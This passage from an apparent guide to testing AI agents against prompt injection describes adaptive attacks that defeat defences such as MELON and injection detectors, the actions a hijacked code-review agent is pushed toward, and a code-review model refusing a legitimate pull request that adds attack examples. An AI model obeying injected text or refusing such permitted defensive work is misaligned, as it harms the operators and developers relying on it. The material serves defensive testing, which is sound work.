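possible outputs, so a test can try every one. None should close an alert that fails the independent conditions. For the code reviewer, the program should try to post twice, edit another pull request, reach an outside server and read every file in its container.

This test doesn't depend on how well the current model resists injection, so its result still holds when the operator changes the model. The tester needs to repeat it when somebody adds a tool, credential or type of output, and should run it in the live system, since GitInject showed how much a simulated runner can leave out.

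### Testing the verdicts with an attacker who adapts

No test can try every possible email, so the operator needs an attacker who learns from failures. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving that attacker plenty of computing power and a full description of the defences. The description made attacks more successful in their tests of MELON. This defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any tool call from the first run. An automated attack without information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. With a description of the design, the attack generated text that had a different effect in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

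Separate detectors also did badly against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Automated attacks aren't enough for a thorough test. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. An operator could run the program first, then have people who know phishing or code review attack the cases it failed to break, using the same feedback the program received.

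Kurakin and colleagues' attack on Gemini 4 Argon kept succeeding in further scenarios after 150 attempts, so a report should state how many attempts the attacker had. Canale found that verdicts changed even without an injection, so testers should compare each altered email with repeated runs of the original. A test of a code reviewer should also check that the approved code is still exploitable, as Gong and colleagues did.

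Nasr and colleagues also warn against relying on a language model to score the results, because an attack may deceive the scoring model too. For a phishing agent, the tester can look up whether the alert closed. For a code review, a person can check whether the comment reports the vulnerability the tester planted.

#### Honest messages that quote an attack

The test should include honest content that quotes injection text, such as security newsletters, forwarded samples and a developer's test cases for a detection tool. Suppose a security company receives 20 emails that use injection text to attack its agent and 180 that only quote it. A perfect detector of injection text would flag all 200, and 90 percent of the flagged emails would be honest.

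Tuning the detector won't solve this. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful attack texts looked like ordinary business notes, and that detectors couldn't catch these without flagging far more legitimate messages. GitHub Next describes the same trade-off for maintainers, who have to decide how aggressively they can filter before false alarms make the system unusable.

A tester can put each attack text in two messages, one a real attack and the other an honest quotation, and measure how often the agent handles both correctly. The agent shouldn't trust text more because it is in quotation marks, since an attacker can add them too. In the phishing design, a quoted injection reaches a reader that has no tools, and the decision to close the alert depends on the sender and links. The alert for a forwarded sample would probably stay open for an analyst, which takes time but doesn't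 label the employee's message as phishing.

A pull request that adds attack examples to a detector's tests may cause a code-review model to refuse the task. The harness should then report the review as incomplete and leave the decision to a maintainer, because treating the refusal as proof of malice would block people who are building defences.
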